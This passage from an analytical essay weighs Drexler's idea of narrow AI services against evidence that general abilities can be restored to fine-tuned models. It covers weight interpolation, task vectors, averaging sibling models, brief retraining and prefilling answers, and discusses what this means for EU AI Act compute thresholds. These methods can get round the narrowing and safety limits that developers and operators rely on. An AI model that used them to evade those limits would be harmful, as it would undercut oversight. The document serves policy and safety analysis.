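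In Drexler's account, a service's limits come from its purpose, its scope of action, the resources it receives and the side effects its developers allow. Software for self-driving cars drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. A future system for cancer research would run experiments in particular laboratories. A system limited in these ways can still have broad knowledge. Drexler's main example is a translation system, which takes in one text and returns another. Knowing a great deal about chemistry, history and psychology would help it translate better without giving it any other task.

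On this view, a medical model can count as separate even if it can still solve equations. Drexler even expected specialised parts of a system to share knowledge. A module for translating chemistry textbooks would benefit from one trained on mathematics, and the best division between them would be soft, chosen for efficiency rather than to restrict what either could do.

Developers can also control what information enters and leaves a service. A system can't use information it never receives, in training or afterwards, and a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. Drexler adds that digital systems can keep learning separate from use. A model can answer a million questions without its weights changing. These arguments hold even if no one understands what the weights represent.

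Drexler also makes a stronger claim about ability itself, that skills far from a system's task will be "reliably absent". He argues that abilities outside the task use resources, so an optimiser that penalises resource use will remove them. An efficient translator will never plan a vehicle's route, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers.

The restoration experiments are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Xie and Alanwar's adapters, HyperRepair's hate-speech model and OpenThinker all suggest that ordinary specialisation leaves much of the ancestor in place. However, Drexler's argument requires an optimiser that substantially penalises computation, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do this. A fine-tuned model has as many weights as its ancestor and uses as much computation per token, whether or not it can still write programs. Training doesn't reward it for becoming smaller,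 so there is no pressure to remove unused abilities.

A developer could come closer to meeting the condition by training a much smaller model to do one job, with no spare capacity. Weight arithmetic would also become harder, because the small model and its ancestor would no longer have the same shape. This seems the most promising way to make a model narrow in its weights as well as its use, and the developer could use the relearning control to test whether it works.

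### One ancestor behind many services

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the report with Drexler before its release, doubted that the services would stay separate. Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system that could also learn new tasks quickly but would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

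Ngo also doubted that people could divide complex work into parts with known roles. For example, writing an essay about somebody's ideas requires an overall impression of them that changes during the writing, and it is unclear which service would hold that impression. A system could learn its own internal divisions, but calling those parts "services" would offer little reassurance, because each lobe of a human brain would then count as a service too.

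The objection is that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified system. Narrowing a general model could avoid this dilemma by producing a powerful service with few abilities outside its task, but this solution is less secure if the missing abilities are still latent in the model. Ngo did agree with Drexler that services would probably take over most difficult intellectual jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them.

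*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, argues that the report's main omission was the foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks. (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services", Drexler's name for the whole collection of services.) Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation $1 billion, all ten cost $1.009 trillion. An eleventh would add only $1 billion, so under those conditions nobody would build the services separately.

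Most important AI systems will therefore descend from a few ancestors, and a fault in one ancestor could spread to services throughout the economy. According to the essay, this risk is partly offset because a small number of developers is easier to control. For weight arithmetic, this means that almost every specialised model will have an ancestor worth blending with, and many siblings.

Specialisation is still likely, according to the essay, because general models cost more to run. After fine-tuning, a company will want to compress the model as far as the task allows. A translation model could become quite small, while a system that does a chief executive's job might need to stay as general as possible. If so, cheap, high-volume services would be most likely to become truly narrow, and the most powerful systems would stay general.

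Drexler has accepted much of this. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a review written four years after the report, he writes that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas one general technology now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. He takes this as support for a different principle, that generality makes specialisation easier. He describes the task focus that fine-tuning and prompts provide as flawed but bounded. He also concedes that language models significantly, though not decisively, weaken his argument that a single general system would be too complex to build.

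The discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* centred on whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, supported or undermined Drexler's view. One commenter argued that the field could have produced a world of modular parts but had instead produced three big laboratories with three big models, whose copies all share the same memories and nearly the same values. The essay's author replied that GPT-4 was general and not very modular but was still a bounded service, and that a human assistant's general education doesn't stop people from dividing labour into jobs.

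The critics were right about how developers would build services, but Drexler's limits on tasks, resources and deployment still hold because they don't depend on how a service is built. The organisation running the model sets those limits. They aren't stored in the model file, so they don't go with it when somebody copies the weights to another computer.

### When the ancestor is already public

One could also argue that restoration changes very little. If the ancestor is free to download, anyone who has the specialised model can have both. They can send general questions to the ancestor and specialised questions to the specialised model, or pass text back and forth between them. On this view, the general ability and the specialised skill were both already available, and merging the models saves some memory and a little programming.

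People with both Qwen3-32B and the prover had a theorem prover that could use a search tool before anyone restored that ability to the prover itself. Chung and colleagues' method of making training examples supports this. When Qwen3-32B searched for theorems and wrote the proofs itself, only 0.46% of the proofs passed Lean's check. When the prover took over Qwen's searches and wrote the final proofs, 21% passed, with no change to either model's weights.

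A developer deciding whether to release a specialised model should therefore ask what it could do when paired with the best general model that anyone can download. Scores for the specialised model alone would be a poor guide to the effect of releasing it, as would evidence that it had lost its general abilities.

But two models working together do not always perform as well as one. In Ge's experiment with invented notations, a single model that switched its own adapters passed about twice as many tasks as specialists working as separate agents. Some jobs need both kinds of knowledge at the same moment, and much is lost when one model has to pass everything to the other as text. The argument also fails if the ancestor is private, because restoration might then give a general ability to people who had no comparable model.

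### Who can restore what

How separate a specialised model is from its ancestor depends as much on a person's access as on the weights, so the same model can be well separated for one person and not at all for another.

| What someone has | What they can do | What still limits them |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted service | Write prompts, and sometimes start the model's answer for it | The operator's checks on what goes in and comes out |
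| A hosted service that accepts training examples or adapters | Retrain the model briefly, or supply another model's training as an adapter | The operator's tests of the customised version |
| A released adapter | Turn it off or down | Very little, since they need the ancestor to use it at all |
| Released weights with a public ancestor | Interpolate, add vectors, retrain | Licences, and in some cases protection against merging |
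| Released weights with a private ancestor | Retrain, or combine the model with its siblings | No way to subtract the ancestor or return to it exactly |

Users of a hosted service can't modify its weights, but they may still be able to reach latent abilities. Forcing OpenThinker to begin its reasoning required control of only the first few tokens of its answer, and some services let users supply those. An operator can add limits outside the model. One proposal in the discussion of the updated CAIS model is to compare each input with the training data and hand anything unfamiliar to a simpler, more trustworthy system. This would suit a car better than a chatbot, whose users often write unfamiliar things. The operator has the weights and can restore the general abilities at any time, so users must partly trust the operator to keep the service narrow.

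Services that train on customers' examples can let customers restore abilities that the examples don't appear to target. The examples that restored Goedel-Prover's function calling were all about Lean proofs, so a person screening them would have found only mathematics. Testing the customised model on abilities both within and outside its task makes more sense than screening the examples. If the service accepts finished adapters, a customer could also import an ability without any training, by approximating a sibling model's task vector with a low-rank one. Whether enough of the ability would survive depends on the vector.

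A released adapter leaves hardly anything to restore, because its user already has the ancestor and can switch the adapter off, even if it is unmergeable. Jang and colleagues describe a "governance gap" for both adapters and full models, in which people can recombine public weights in ways that bypass the safety measures or licence terms the weights' creator relied on.

Most of the experiments cover specialised models with released weights and a public ancestor. Blending can cost less than a dollar, as it did for Feng and colleagues' Rust model. Withdrawing the ancestor later would not help much, because people who have already downloaded it will keep their copies.

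A private ancestor rules out interpolation and makes it impossible to calculate a task vector from it. Several public siblings can partly replace it, though. The average of N siblings is the ancestor plus the average of their task vectors. If those vectors all have length ℓ and are at right angles to each other, the average lies at a distance of

ℓ / √N

from the ancestor. Four siblings halve the distance, and sixteen cut it to a quarter. Real siblings often share some training, such as the same instruction data, and averaging won't remove what they share. A company that keeps its general model private but publishes many narrow versions of it is still giving away a rough copy of the original.

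Brief retraining doesn't need the ancestor, only examples of the missing ability. Chung and colleagues used the prover's ancestor to write their examples, but they mention that GPT-OSS-120B, an unrelated open model, can also plan and make tool calls. Keeping the ancestor private is therefore a good defence against someone importing its weights, but it does little to prevent them from using brief retraining to recover abilities the specialised model has kept.

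### Rules that count training compute

Regulators need a way to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The European Union's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models duties such as documenting the training process. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 explain when someone who modifies another provider's model takes on those duties. The guidelines are meant to cover modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original.

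A modifier who can't find or estimate the original figure uses a fixed one instead. The fixed figure is a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models, and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

A hypothetical model with 32 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, shows how far the compute for weight arithmetic falls below the limit. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight per token, or about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations in total. The limit is a third of that, about 9.6 × 10²³. The two training rows below assume that every example is 16,384 tokens long, the maximum in Chung and colleagues' retraining.

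| Modification | Operations | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a task vector and adding it | 10¹¹ | 1 part in 10 trillion |
| Retraining on 100 examples, 128 times each | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1 part in 24,000 |
| Specialising on 1.8 million examples, once each | 6 × 10²¹ | 1 part in 170 |

Even the specialisation is far below the limit, so narrowing a model and restoring it both count as minor changes under the criterion. The retraining would still be about 800 times too small to meet the fixed figure of a third of 10²³.

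A chat vector is a product of the sibling's training, so it would be reasonable to count the computation used in that training when the vector is added to another model. Counting it would rarely change the result, because conversation and reasoning training usually take far less computation than pretraining. For example, the reasoning vector that Oguchi and colleagues used came from training on about 1,000 worked examples.

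There are still good reasons to measure computation. Computation is easier to audit than ability, and a low limit would turn thousands of hobbyists and small companies into providers with legal duties. Restoration also mostly recombines abilities that others have already released, and the original providers keep their duties for those, so the rule may miss little of importance if the ancestor is public.

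The mismatch is more serious for deciding which models count as general. The guidelines exclude models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, even if training them took a great deal of computation. That makes sense for a speech model built from scratch, but a narrowed descendant of a general model could produce similar test scores for a very different reason. Abro and Tahir's medical model, for example, seemed unable to do school mathematics until they averaged its weights with its ancestor's. Anyone assessing a claim that such a model is narrow should test it before and after trying to restore its abilities with a method that takes little computation.
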